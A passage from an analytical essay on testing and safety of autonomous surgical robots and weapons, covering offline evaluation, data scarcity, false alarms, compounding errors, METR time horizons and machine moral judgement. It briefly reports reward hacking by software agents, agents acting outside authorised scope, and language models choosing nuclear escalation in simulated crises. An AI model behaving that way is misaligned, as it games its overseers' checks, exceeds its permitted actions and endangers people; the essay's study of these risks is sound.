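How to count the fourth rabbit depends on what the trial is meant to test. The policy was never used on it, so the policy's record is three successes in three, and its failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. The whole system, which is what a hospital would buy, succeeded in three of four, and the equivalent bound is about 75 per cent.

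The surgeon had to choose the phases because the software couldn't. Yee and colleagues had trained a program to work out the phase from the video, but during the rabbit operations it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of the control steps, about as often as if it had picked one of the four phases at random. They blame distribution shift, since the pictures from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) differed from those in training. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, the program had typically jumped to the last phase within about 11 seconds. It could only move forwards through the phases, so it couldn't correct a premature jump. In the three successes, the policy controlled the movements of the cut, but the surgeon used keypresses to tell it when to cut.

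### Closer imitation, less safe behaviour

Trials on animals are slow and expensive, so developers often compare policies offline first. They run each policy on recordings that it didn't train on and measure how far the next movement it predicts is from what the surgeon did. The average difference is the offline error. If a low offline error meant safe behaviour, developers could test a policy on thousands of recordings and would need fewer operations.

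Yee and colleagues found that it could mean the opposite. They compared 31 designs by having each one operate 16 times in a simulator. If an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from the point where it entered the body, they stopped the attempt and counted a violation. This happened, for example, when a policy pushed too hard on the tissue.

One set of designs differed in how much the training could change the network that processes the camera images. This network had already learned to recognise visual patterns from other pictures. The team kept it fixed in one design and let the rabbit recordings alter between one and four of its layers in the others:

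| Layers altered | Offline error | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% |

The designs that imitated the surgeon most closely on the recordings were the most dangerous in the simulator. A likely reason is that the offline test only includes situations that the surgeon got into. Once a policy is in control, its own movements determine what the camera sees next, and it soon encounters views that are not in any recording. A network fitted closely to one set of recordings may handle those views worse. But Yee and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the simulator's artificial images may also have put the heavily altered networks at a disadvantage.

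The cause is clearer in another comparison. The depth sensor lagged about a third of a second behind those for tilt and rotation, and the team normally corrected each sensor's delay before training. When they left the delays in, the offline error improved from 0.148 to 0.138, but the share of attempts in which the robot lifted the appendix without a violation fell from 81 to 19 per cent. The test recordings contained the same timing fault as the training recordings, so a policy could score well offline by reproducing it. But on the robot, the fault kept the instrument from tilting and advancing together, which lifting requires.

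These percentages are rough because each comes from 16 attempts. A low violation rate can also be misleading, because a policy that does nothing never commits a violation. The team therefore chose the design with one altered layer, which most often reached the appendix, lifted it and closed the second instrument on the tissue without a violation. It did so in 81 per cent of attempts. Nelson and colleagues also found that offline error was a poor guide to success when they developed their stitching policy. A developer with thousands of recordings and few trials can therefore measure offline error precisely and still not know whether the robot is safe.

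Yee and colleagues also tested whether training on dead tissue could make up for a shortage of recordings from living animals. They trained some policies on the live recordings alone, and others first on 533 recordings of appendectomies on two rabbit cadavers and then on the live recordings. With only a quarter of the live recordings, the cadaver training reduced the offline error from 1.413 to 1.221. It made practically no difference with half of them (1.176 against 1.173) and very little with all of them (1.157 against 1.173). Every version passed the same checks, such as whether the policy closed the jaws and switched on the current at the right moments in recordings it hadn't seen.

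They conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they measured the benefit only with offline tests and never directly compared the two kinds of policy in animals. They had also changed the sensors and one of the instruments between the two sets of recordings, so dead tissue may not be the only reason the cadaver recordings helped so little. The cadavers were still useful for building the simulator, which the team based on measurements of them and used to choose the design that later operated on the live rabbits.

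### Data from the battlefield

A surgical laboratory that needs more data can record more operations. Armies can run exercises, but they can't stage a war just to record it. Holland Michel (2021) explains in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that to work as intended, an autonomous military system has to collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used, and that war makes each of these requirements difficult to meet.

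*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's work, lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data in development and in use. All four could occur in one attack if smoke hides half a street, dust coats the lens, the enemy has put out decoys, and the houses look nothing like those on the training range.

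Data from real combat also give a distorted picture of it. A drone films what its pilot chose to follow, so its footage tends to heavily overrepresent soldiers and vehicles and underrepresent passers-by. The situations that matter most for avoiding a wrongful attack may hardly appear. For example, a dataset might contain ten thousand pictures of tanks and only a handful of a wounded soldier trying to surrender. Someone also has to label the footage before a machine can learn from it. If it shows a man carrying something long through a field, the people who know whether it was a rifle or a spade may be on the other side of the front.

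An enemy also makes all of this harder on purpose. The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024) describes a program that learns in peacetime to look for a certain feature or behaviour, which the enemy abandons after a few weeks of fighting. The program might also mistake a farmer digging a drainage ditch for a soldier digging a trench. Surgeons don't face an opponent who deliberately changes what they see.

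An adapting enemy also undermines the zero-failure bound. Three thousand clean trials show only that failures are rare under the conditions of those trials. If the enemy finds a kind of camouflage or decoy that defeats the weapon, they will keep using it, and a failure that was rare in testing could become common within a week.

Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", meaning that people can be sure they will happen but can't foresee what they will be. UNIDIR's (2021) announcement of the report quotes him as saying that autonomous systems are "unique" among complex weapons in this respect. That is probably too strong, since complicated machines of every kind have failed in ways nobody foresaw. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim, and the argument still applies to much more capable software than existed in 2021, because better software doesn't stop an enemy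 from changing tactics.

Spazian and colleagues think limited autonomy could still be workable and lawful for specific tasks under specific conditions. Shooting down missiles at sea, as the Phalanx does, would be an example.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

A program that has passed a very demanding test can still be wrong about most of what it flags if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in a town is a lawful target, and that a program examines everyone and flags 99 per cent of the lawful targets and 1 per cent of everybody else. About 10 in every 11 people it flags would not be lawful targets.

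In a town of 100,000 people there are 100 lawful targets, and the program flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. Of the 1,098 people it flags, about 10 in every 11 are not lawful targets.

The result depends heavily on where the program is working. If half of the people in view were lawful targets, as they might be around a military position, 99 of every 100 people the same program flagged would be lawful targets. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians would see this much better figure. The Strategist asks whether 95 per cent accuracy is good enough for decisions about life and death, but no one can say what that figure would mean in practice without knowing what share of the people present are lawful targets.

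A lower rate of false alarms would help. At 0.1 per cent, about half of the flagged people in the town would be lawful targets, and at 0.01 per cent about nine in ten. But to show that the rate was as low as 0.01 per cent, the developers would, by the zero-failure bound, have to test the agent on about 30,000 civilians without a single false alarm. They could use pictures instead of live trials, but the pictures would have to show many different people like those in the town, living as people do in a war, so 30,000 frames of the same few hundred actors would not be enough.

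False alarms are already a problem for machines in public places. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026) reports that in 50 per cent of crashes involving self-driving cars, another vehicle ran into the back of the car, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. It suspects that many of these cars had braked hard for an obstacle that wasn't there. The figures aren't enough to confirm this, since a car may also brake too sharply for a real obstacle. But obstacles are rare events too. Because the road ahead is clear nearly all the time, even a small rate of false detections gives a car many chances to brake for nothing.

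### Is the shortage temporary?

Many researchers would reply that data has been scarce only because nobody had seriously tried to collect it. Surgery provides a good deal of evidence for this. For more than a decade, the main public dataset of surgical robot movements contained about three hours of demonstrations. Open-H-Embodiment has 780 hours, from 20 kinds of robot. About 499 of those hours come from operations on patients, and a single manufacturer, CMR Surgical, supplied nearly all of them.

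Nelson and colleagues used the surgical recordings to train GR00T-H, a general policy that other teams can adapt to their own robots. After further training on about six hours of stitching demonstrations, it completed a whole stitch on a silicone pad, from picking up the needle to tying the knot, in 5 of 20 attempts, while three other policies completed none. GR00T-H succeeded in 54 per cent of the individual tasks when the wound was unfamiliar and the lighting was different, compared with 30 per cent for the same model trained without the surgical recordings.

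It also left large gaps. On pork belly, GR00T-H averaged 64 per cent success across the 29 separate steps of a stitch, but it cut the thread in only two or three attempts in ten. Only three hours of the dataset come from work on live animals. Most of the recordings show things going well, so they contain little that could teach a robot what to do after a mistake. When Yee and colleagues adapted GR00T-H to the rabbit appendectomy, it never closed an instrument on the tissue in their simulator.

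Surgical videos are another plentiful source of examples, but they don't record the robot's movements. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the movements from the picture, with an average error of 6 to 10 millimetres, depending on the instrument. Adding 500 of these videos to the 500 pad demonstrations raised ACT's score on the pig organs from 1 in 20 to 10 in 20. In a second task, cutting a duct or an artery next to a gallbladder, adding videos raised its score on real organs from 3 in 20 to 14 in 20.

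To check what the policies were learning from the videos, the team also kept the pictures but replaced the estimated movements with zeros. Most of the benefit disappeared, so even rough estimates were useful. The result for cutting is a little less impressive than it looks, because the videos for that task showed gallbladders outside the body, much like those in the test. Learning from videos of patients and then operating on a living animal would be a harder test.

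Models pretrained on data from other robots or on large collections of pictures may also need fewer new examples. In the thread-grasping study, one such model, π0, succeeded 65 per cent of the time with only 64 demonstrations, and 50 per cent of the time after the team removed the drape. But it was generally the weakest of the three policies that Chen and colleagues tested, so training on ordinary objects doesn't always carry over to surgery.

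Large datasets, videos and pretrained models all ease the shortage of training examples, but they do almost nothing about the shortage of trials that test a policy. Even a policy trained on a million operations would start with no trials of its own. Chen and colleagues tested each policy 20 times per setting, and Nelson and colleagues tested GR00T-H only on artificial material and dead tissue.

Simulation is more promising because it can supply examples and stand in for trials. Nelson and colleagues trained a program that takes one picture from an operation and a list of movements, then generates a video of what would happen next. They had used a similar, earlier program to compare versions of GR00T-H before spending time on a real robot, and previous work had found that the earlier program's scores closely tracked success on the real machine.

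Simulating three thousand operations might take only days, but a run without failures would put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator. The real rate could be higher or lower. The new program's videos are less accurate for tissue than for laboratory benches, and the measurements Nelson and colleagues used don't show whether the instruments are in the right place or whether the tissue reacts realistically. A simulator can also overstate the risk. The design Yee and colleagues chose for the rabbits produced violations in 19 per cent of its simulated attempts, but none in about 18 minutes on a real cadaver. For now, simulators are better suited to rejecting bad policies than to proving that a good one is safe.

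For weapons, the nearest equivalent to Open-H-Embodiment is the data from the war in Ukraine, which Ukraine has begun to share with its allies so they can train their own systems. This should ease the shortage of examples considerably, since the footage shows real vehicles under real camouflage. The footage could also help test finished systems if the allies keep some of it out of training. But this test would be offline, with the weaknesses Yee and colleagues found, and it would cover only one enemy in one landscape. An army fighting somewhere else would face new equipment and a different civilian population. Even in Ukraine, last year's footage shows tactics that both sides may have dropped.

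Surgical trial data could become less scarce as robots do more work under supervision, because each operation adds to the record and human anatomy doesn't change from year to year. But a weapon's record goes out of date whenever the enemy changes tactics, so its developers may never finish collecting the evidence they need.

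## Which safety problems remain unsolved when mistakes cannot be undone?

A surgical robot that drops a needle can pick it up, but if it cuts the wrong duct, the patient may need a second, harder operation. A missile strike can't be undone at all. With more data, engineers would know how often such mistakes happen, but they wouldn't always know how to prevent them.

### How small errors add up

SRT-H had to get through 17 steps for each gallbladder. If failures at different steps are independent, raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 99 per cent raises the share of operations completed from 42 to 84 per cent (0.99^17). To complete 99.9 per cent of them, the robot would need a success rate per step of

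p = 0.999^(1/17) ≈ 0.99994

which is about one failure in 17,000 steps.

Even a good factory robot can fall far short of that. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That rate can be acceptable in a factory if somebody can pick up the parts the robot drops.

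A surgical robot would complete many more operations if it could detect its errors and correct them before they did harm. The figures in the table are for an operation with 17 steps and a 1% chance of error at each step.

| Share of errors it repairs | Steps that still fail | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 98.3% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| 99.4% | about 1 in 17,000 | 99.9% |

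Two of the 17 steps are cuts, which the robot cannot undo. Suppose it could fix every mistake except a bad cut, and made each cut correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would still succeed in only 98 per cent of operations. To reach 99.9 per cent, it would have to make each cut correctly 99.95 per cent of the time. A developer who can run only a few trials would therefore learn more from testing the cuts than from testing every step equally.

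Someone must also notice an error before it can be repaired. The computer scientist Thilo Stadelmann explains in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a trained model gives an answer, usually with confidence, even when its input is unlike anything in its training data. He describes an inspection system that judges each image correctly 95 per cent of the time. If each item requires 30 images, the system makes at least one mistake on 78.5 per cent of items, and its output does not show which images it got wrong.

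These calculations all assume that errors are independent, which is rarely strictly true. A dirty lens might spoil five steps of the same operation. When errors cluster like this, more operations finish without any error than the formula predicts. But the dirty lens may also keep the robot from seeing its errors, so that it corrects fewer of them.

### The price of reliability

The best measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer come from software agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts how often a model will succeed at tasks of each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, so it measures how difficult the task is, not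 how long the agent can run alone.

In May 2026 METR estimated the length of tasks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can complete at 16 hours or more for 50 per cent success, but only about three hours for 80 per cent. The drop was proportionally even steeper for an earlier model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its task lengths as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

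Estimates of the longest time horizons are also very uncertain, because the strongest models solve most of the hard tasks, leaving few that can test their limits. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Surgery and combat need far more than 80 per cent reliability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. As a rough estimate, a curve of the type METR uses that passes through 16 hours at 50 per cent and three hours at 80 per cent reaches 99 per cent at about four minutes. This estimate goes well beyond the data, and METR expects horizons at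 high reliability to grow at much the same pace as the others, which would soon raise the four-minute figure.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new measurements include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly where a computer could check the answer, but they were weaker where the work took judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI models, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

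None of this directly measures how an agent would perform in surgery or combat. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR says that none of them involves other autonomous agents and that very few punish mistakes, in a list of differences from real work quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Combat always involves opponents, and some surgical mistakes have severe consequences. METR also found that time horizons vary widely between fields when it compared several, including self-driving, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Even within software, the benchmark may overstate the models' abilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work at OpenAI and Google, that agents there manage much shorter tasks.

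The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of its danger. In the rabbit appendectomies, the policy took 34 seconds or less to go from its first approach to the end of the cut. Time isn't a consistent measure of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes.

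Long horizons may also fail to carry over for a more basic reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again. The same skill would help a robot that had missed a grasp, but not one that had already cut the wrong tube.

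### Doing what people asked for

An agent can also follow its instructions and still do harm, because people rarely specify everything they want. For example, a surgical robot told to stop all visible bleeding could do so by clipping an artery that the liver needs, or by pointing the camera away from the bleeding.

In tests, software agents sometimes score well without doing what the task was for, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its results for signs of this, and human reviewers check the suspicious runs and correct the scores. In 2026 several AI laboratories reported agents acting outside their authorised scope, so the problem is not limited to benchmark scores.

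More capable models may get better at working out what people left unsaid, which would weaken the objection. But although reviewers can mark down a bad test run after it has finished, if a weapon misreads its orders, a review after the attack cannot undo the harm.

### An enemy who lies

Better instructions don't help if the enemy is feeding the machine false information. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. Outside one plant, Iraq put up a sign in English saying it was a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant and said the sign was a ruse to hide a biological weapons facility. People still disagree about whether the plant was a legitimate target.

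The sign was easy to read, but to decide whether to believe it, the attackers needed to know whether the plant had ever made baby milk, whether Iraq could have converted it, and why anyone had written the sign in English. A program that identified buildings perfectly from the air could not have answered those questions.

People made that decision, so the case doesn't show that machines are easier to fool. But every copy of a program has the same blind spots. Two pilots might disagree about a suspicious convoy, whereas a pattern of paint that makes one drone mistake a bus for a troop carrier will probably work on every other drone with the same software.

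Some tricks that no soldier would fall for might work on a machine. Stadelmann describes a language model that was given a question about a boy who needs an operation and a surgeon "who is the boy's father". Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model answered that the surgeon was his mother, because the question resembled a well-known riddle with that answer. An enemy could exploit this weakness by surrounding a target with objects usually found around something else.

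Cummings wants a moratorium on generative AI in weapon control until developers can predict when it will produce false information. Much of her evidence that these models reason badly comes from GPT-4, which newer models far outperform. Her point about deception doesn't depend on that evidence, because although better models may detect more tricks, an enemy can also use them to invent new ones.

### When blood hides the wound

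A surgical robot has no enemy, but bleeding can take away several of its abilities at once. Blood covers the tissue, hides the source of the bleeding and may splash the lens. The robot needs a clear view to judge depth, find its instruments and recognise what it is about to clip. When blood blocks that view, errors in these tasks are no longer independent, and the robot is least able to detect them when they are most dangerous to the patient.

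When bleeding starts, a surgeon will often press on the spot to slow it while she looks for the source. A robot that immediately clipped its best guess at the source could close the bile duct. SRT-H's trials with red dye provide little evidence about how a robot would handle bleeding, because there was no heartbeat to keep blood flowing into view.

Surgical robots can handle moving tissue more easily when the movement repeats. STAR could time its stitches to an animal's breathing because one breath is much like the next, but a cough or a slipping instrument can't be predicted this way. The robot also moves the tissue when it stretches it for a cut, and the tissue springs back as it is cut. A robot working from an image taken a second earlier may then put the next clip in the wrong place.

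These engineering problems are hard, but nothing about them rules out a solution. This objection would be much weaker if a robot could find and control bleeding in thousands of living animals under varied conditions.

### Faster than people can follow

Two automated weapons can each work as designed and still cause a disaster together. Suppose two countries guard a border with drones, and each side's software meets any threat with a slightly stronger one. One side's drone drifts off course. The other side's software responds by aiming a weapon at it, and the first side's software classifies this as preparation to fire and escalates in turn. If each response takes a tenth of a second, the two sides will exchange 20 responses in two seconds, probably before an officer finishes reading the first alert.

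Neither army could test for this properly without the other's software. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites earlier writers who warned that machine speed could outpace human deliberation and leave leaders less time to decide in a nuclear crisis. These warnings rest mostly on reasoning, since no war has yet tested them.

In 2023, according to Cummings, a Russian jet flew very close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. Time delays kept the remote crew from intervening, and the US Air Force lost the aircraft. Cummings thinks that ideally the drone would have changed course, height or speed by itself. Evasion would be much safer to automate than shooting back, because an unnecessary turn would do little harm, whereas shooting by mistake could start a battle.

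### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment with real crises, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which one model played eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models from three starting situations, with ten runs of each, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

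All five models escalated, even when the simulation began without a conflict. In those neutral runs, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Only 0.21 per cent of its actions were nuclear, but with eight countries acting for two weeks, it averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, chose a nuclear action about 7 per cent of the time.

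Those models are long out of date. Payne ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. Each announced what it intended to do, then chose its actual action from about 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side responsible knew this had happened.

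Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of Payne's war games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, though Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a simulated accident escalated to all-out nuclear war.

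Payne, however, calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The models had something to win, but no real lives were at stake. They may have treated the crisis as a strategy game, in which case their choices wouldn't show what they would do with real weapons. All the players were models, so the games don't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Rivera and colleagues didn't tell their models that they were in a simulation, but they still describe their results as a proof of concept.

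A study with a different design found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so newer models can't fully explain the difference. The benchmark asked for a single choice from five options, whereas Payne's models had to make repeated choices against an opponent that responded.

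Repetition explains some of the gap. Of the models Jensen and colleagues tested, the Gemini model chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. At that rate, it would have about a 32 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at least once in 20 independent decisions. That is well below 95 per cent, so the opponent's behaviour or the rules of Payne's game probably mattered too.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues had no correct or human answers for comparison, so they can't say any particular answer was wrong. But a commander would have good reason to distrust an adviser who recommended a nuclear threat one time and something else the next, given the same facts.

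These results concern language models that advise or command. They provide very little evidence about a weapon like the Harpy, which cannot threaten or negotiate.

### Interlocks and narrow conditions

Engineers rarely expect to remove every error from a complicated machine, so they also try to limit what an error can do. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. A surgical robot's interlock, for example, might keep the cutting current off unless both instruments are in view and close to the planned cut. An interlock can be simple enough to test thoroughly, and it still works when the trained policy has gone wrong. The program that halted a robot arm in the fourth rabbit served a similar purpose.

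An interlock can check only what it can measure. Measuring a blade's distance from the planned cut is easy, but telling whether the tube between the blades is the artery or the bile duct is much harder. If the interlock relies on the same camera as the policy, one smear of blood may make both fail. An interlock also needs a safety margin. The two simulated accidents that took GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war started from choices that were already extreme, so a rule forbidding only the last step would not have helped.

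For weapons, an obvious interlock is to require a person's approval before the first shot. This would interrupt the spiral between the two sets of border drones. But if the attack is real, the side waiting for approval may lose its drones, so each side has a reason to leave the interlock out unless it trusts the other to keep one.

Engineers can also confine a machine to conditions in which they have tested it, as in laser eye surgery. This avoids much of the distribution shift that makes trained policies fail, but someone or something must still detect when those conditions no longer hold. Stadelmann mentions methods that flag unfamiliar inputs, but says that they often need a lot of computing power and expertise, that many commercial systems lack them, and that a model can still be wrong with high confidence. A hospital can choose which patients are suitable for the robot, but an army has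 less control over conditions because the enemy also influences where the fighting takes place.

### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest safeguard is to stop and wait for a person. It worked in the fourth rabbit because the arm hadn't yet moved and a surgeon was standing by. Stopping halfway through the cut in one of the other three could have left the appendix bleeding or leaking, and finishing the cut might have been safer.

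The safe way to stop a surgical robot changes from moment to moment. An arm holding an artery closed should keep holding it, but an arm with a needle through the bowel shouldn't lock rigidly in place, because the animal's next breath could tear the tissue. The robot therefore has to identify what it is doing to stop safely, and it may be stopping because it can no longer do so. Cars that brake for nonexistent obstacles have a milder version of this problem.

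A missile in flight can't stop and wait. The crew that launched it may be able to order it to turn away or destroy itself, but jamming may block the order, and the wreckage will still fall somewhere. Holding fire can be just as dangerous. If the Phalanx stopped shooting whenever an object looked unusual, it would spare a friendly aircraft on a strange course, but it would also let through an unusual-looking enemy missile. The crew would have only seconds to tell which was coming.

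## Can a machine make the moral judgements that killing requires?

When a ship's crew know that an approaching object is an enemy missile, they have no moral reason to hesitate before shooting it down. But someone who knows all the facts about a human target may still have to judge whether killing them is justified. Many critics of autonomous weapons think no machine can make this judgement, and others think a machine shouldn't make it even if it can.

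### A fighter in a ditch

Suppose a drone that selects its own targets is flying ahead of some soldiers and finds an enemy fighter lying in a ditch beside his rifle, with one arm raised. He may be badly wounded, he may want to surrender, or he may be pretending in order to lure the soldiers closer. The law of war forbids attacking him if he is too hurt to defend himself or has clearly shown he wants to surrender, provided he does nothing hostile. If he is pretending, the drone may lawfully attack him.

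In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the example of a gravely wounded soldier who has lost his comrades. He isn't a legitimate target, even if he has had no chance to surrender, but it may be extremely hard for a robot to tell him from a soldier lying in ambush. Similarly, a warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, threatens nobody but may look like any other warship on radar.

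Much of what the drone needs to find out is factual. It might detect blood, or measure how far the man's hand is from his rifle. It can't see why he has raised his arm, but his intention is also a fact, and better software might infer it more reliably. The facts are more complicated if he wears no uniform. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as taking part only if it is likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his sheep isn't taking part, but a program that correctly recognises the rifle could still mistake him for a fighter.

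Somebody also has to decide how sure the drone must be before it shoots. Let p be the probability that the man is about to attack. Let H be how bad it would be to hold fire if he is, and W how bad it would be to kill him if he isn't. On a simple calculation of expected harm, shooting is the better choice only if

p × H > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the drone should shoot when p is above 50 per cent. If killing a helpless man is nine times as bad as the other mistake, p has to be above 90 per cent. Better sensors can move p closer to 0 or 1, but no sensor can measure W or H. The law doesn't give a number either. It protects anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight, and people have to judge what an attacker should have recognised.

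The rule of proportionality requires even more evaluation. Suppose the man really is waiting in ambush, but a family of four is sheltering in a barn nearby, and the drone's missile has a 50 per cent chance of killing all of them, so the expected toll is two civilians. Sparrow explains that whether this is excessive depends on how much the attack would achieve, whether the soldiers could achieve it another way, and whether they would get another chance if they waited. Heyns (2013), in the United Nations *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, adds that a target's value changes constantly during a conflict. Lawyers explain the rule with ideas such as good faith and what a reasonable commander would do, and Heyns leaves open how far programmers could translate these into software.

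### Can anyone write the rules down?

One way to get a machine to judge such cases is to write down how a good judge would decide them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that nobody can do this. A philosophy blog post, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), lays out their argument in steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning that they can reduce it to a complete list of principles.
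2. People can't codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

Most of the support for the second step comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any set of moral rules mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however subtle the rules are. The fighter in the ditch illustrates this. A programmer might start with a rule against shooting anyone who has raised an arm. But the man might be about to throw a grenade, so she adds an exception for people holding something. He might be holding a white cloth, so she adds an exception to the exception, and then has to consider that the cloth could be wrapped around a grenade. Jonathan Dancy went further than McDowell and denied that moral judgement uses general principles at all. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought that a single principle underlies all of morality, accepted that practical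 rules of conduct always need exceptions.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks written rules can still be very useful, and he proposed a design called an ethical governor to apply them, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor is separate from the software that finds targets and plans attacks, and it checks every proposed attack before the weapon can fire. It contains prohibitions taken from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and obligations that specify what force the mission requires. It blocks any attack that would break a prohibition or that no obligation supports, so the weapon does not fire by default. For the remaining attacks, it estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aiming point, and rejects any option whose harm is too great for the target's military importance.

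This design doesn't need a complete list of moral principles, because it only has to stop the worst attacks and can err on the side of caution. A rule against shooting anyone who is lying down would protect the wounded man. It would also let a man lying in ambush fire first, but an army might accept that if he could hit only the drone. Arkin's wider claim that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers relies partly on robots' ability to take such risks.

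Sparrow objects that the governor treats ethics as clear rules with a clear order of priority. Whether a killing is murder, for instance, depends on ideas such as intention, rights and legitimacy, which a machine would have to apply correctly to new situations. The governor also depends on other software for its facts. It can enforce a ban on attacking the wounded only if another program has classified the man as wounded. And to handle the family in the barn, it needs a limit on how many civilian deaths are acceptable to kill one fighter. Whoever set that limit made the moral judgement, perhaps months earlier, without knowing about this barn or this fighter. Arkin's governor therefore doesn't refute McDowell, because it lets a machine keep within some moral limits without judging anything for itself.

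Arkin also suggested that a human operator could watch the robot's reasoning and step in, and others have proposed that the robot should call a person when it reaches a case it can't resolve. Sparrow replies that a machine would need as much moral understanding to recognise a hard case as to decide it. That seems too strong, since a medical student can often tell that a patient's condition is beyond her without being able to treat it. But she won't always notice, and neither would a drone. If it misread the man's raised arm with high confidence, nothing would prompt it to call anyone.

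The weapon may not need moral judgement. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes a 2018 argument by Burri that a conscientious officer could deploy these weapons only where they can identify conditions that are enough to make killing permissible. The officer would supply the moral judgement, and the machine would check whether the conditions hold. Sparrow accepts much of this. Few civilians are near submarines, and tanks and military aircraft have distinctive shapes and signals, so a weapon confined to a carefully chosen area might rarely attack anything it shouldn't. But he still sees a serious problem with enemies who have surrendered or can no longer fight. An officer who sends a weapon to hunt warships can't know in advance which will be sinking when it arrives.

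### Learning judgement from examples

The blog post's main criticism is of the argument's first step, which assumes that a machine needs written principles. Programmers don't have to write them if the machine can infer its own from a large number of examples. That was a promising possibility in 2015, and language models have since provided strong evidence for it. They learned from enormous amounts of text in which people argue about promises, mercy and war, and developers then trained them further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Some developers also give their models written principles, but nobody has written a complete code that determines what a model will conclude about the man in the ditch.

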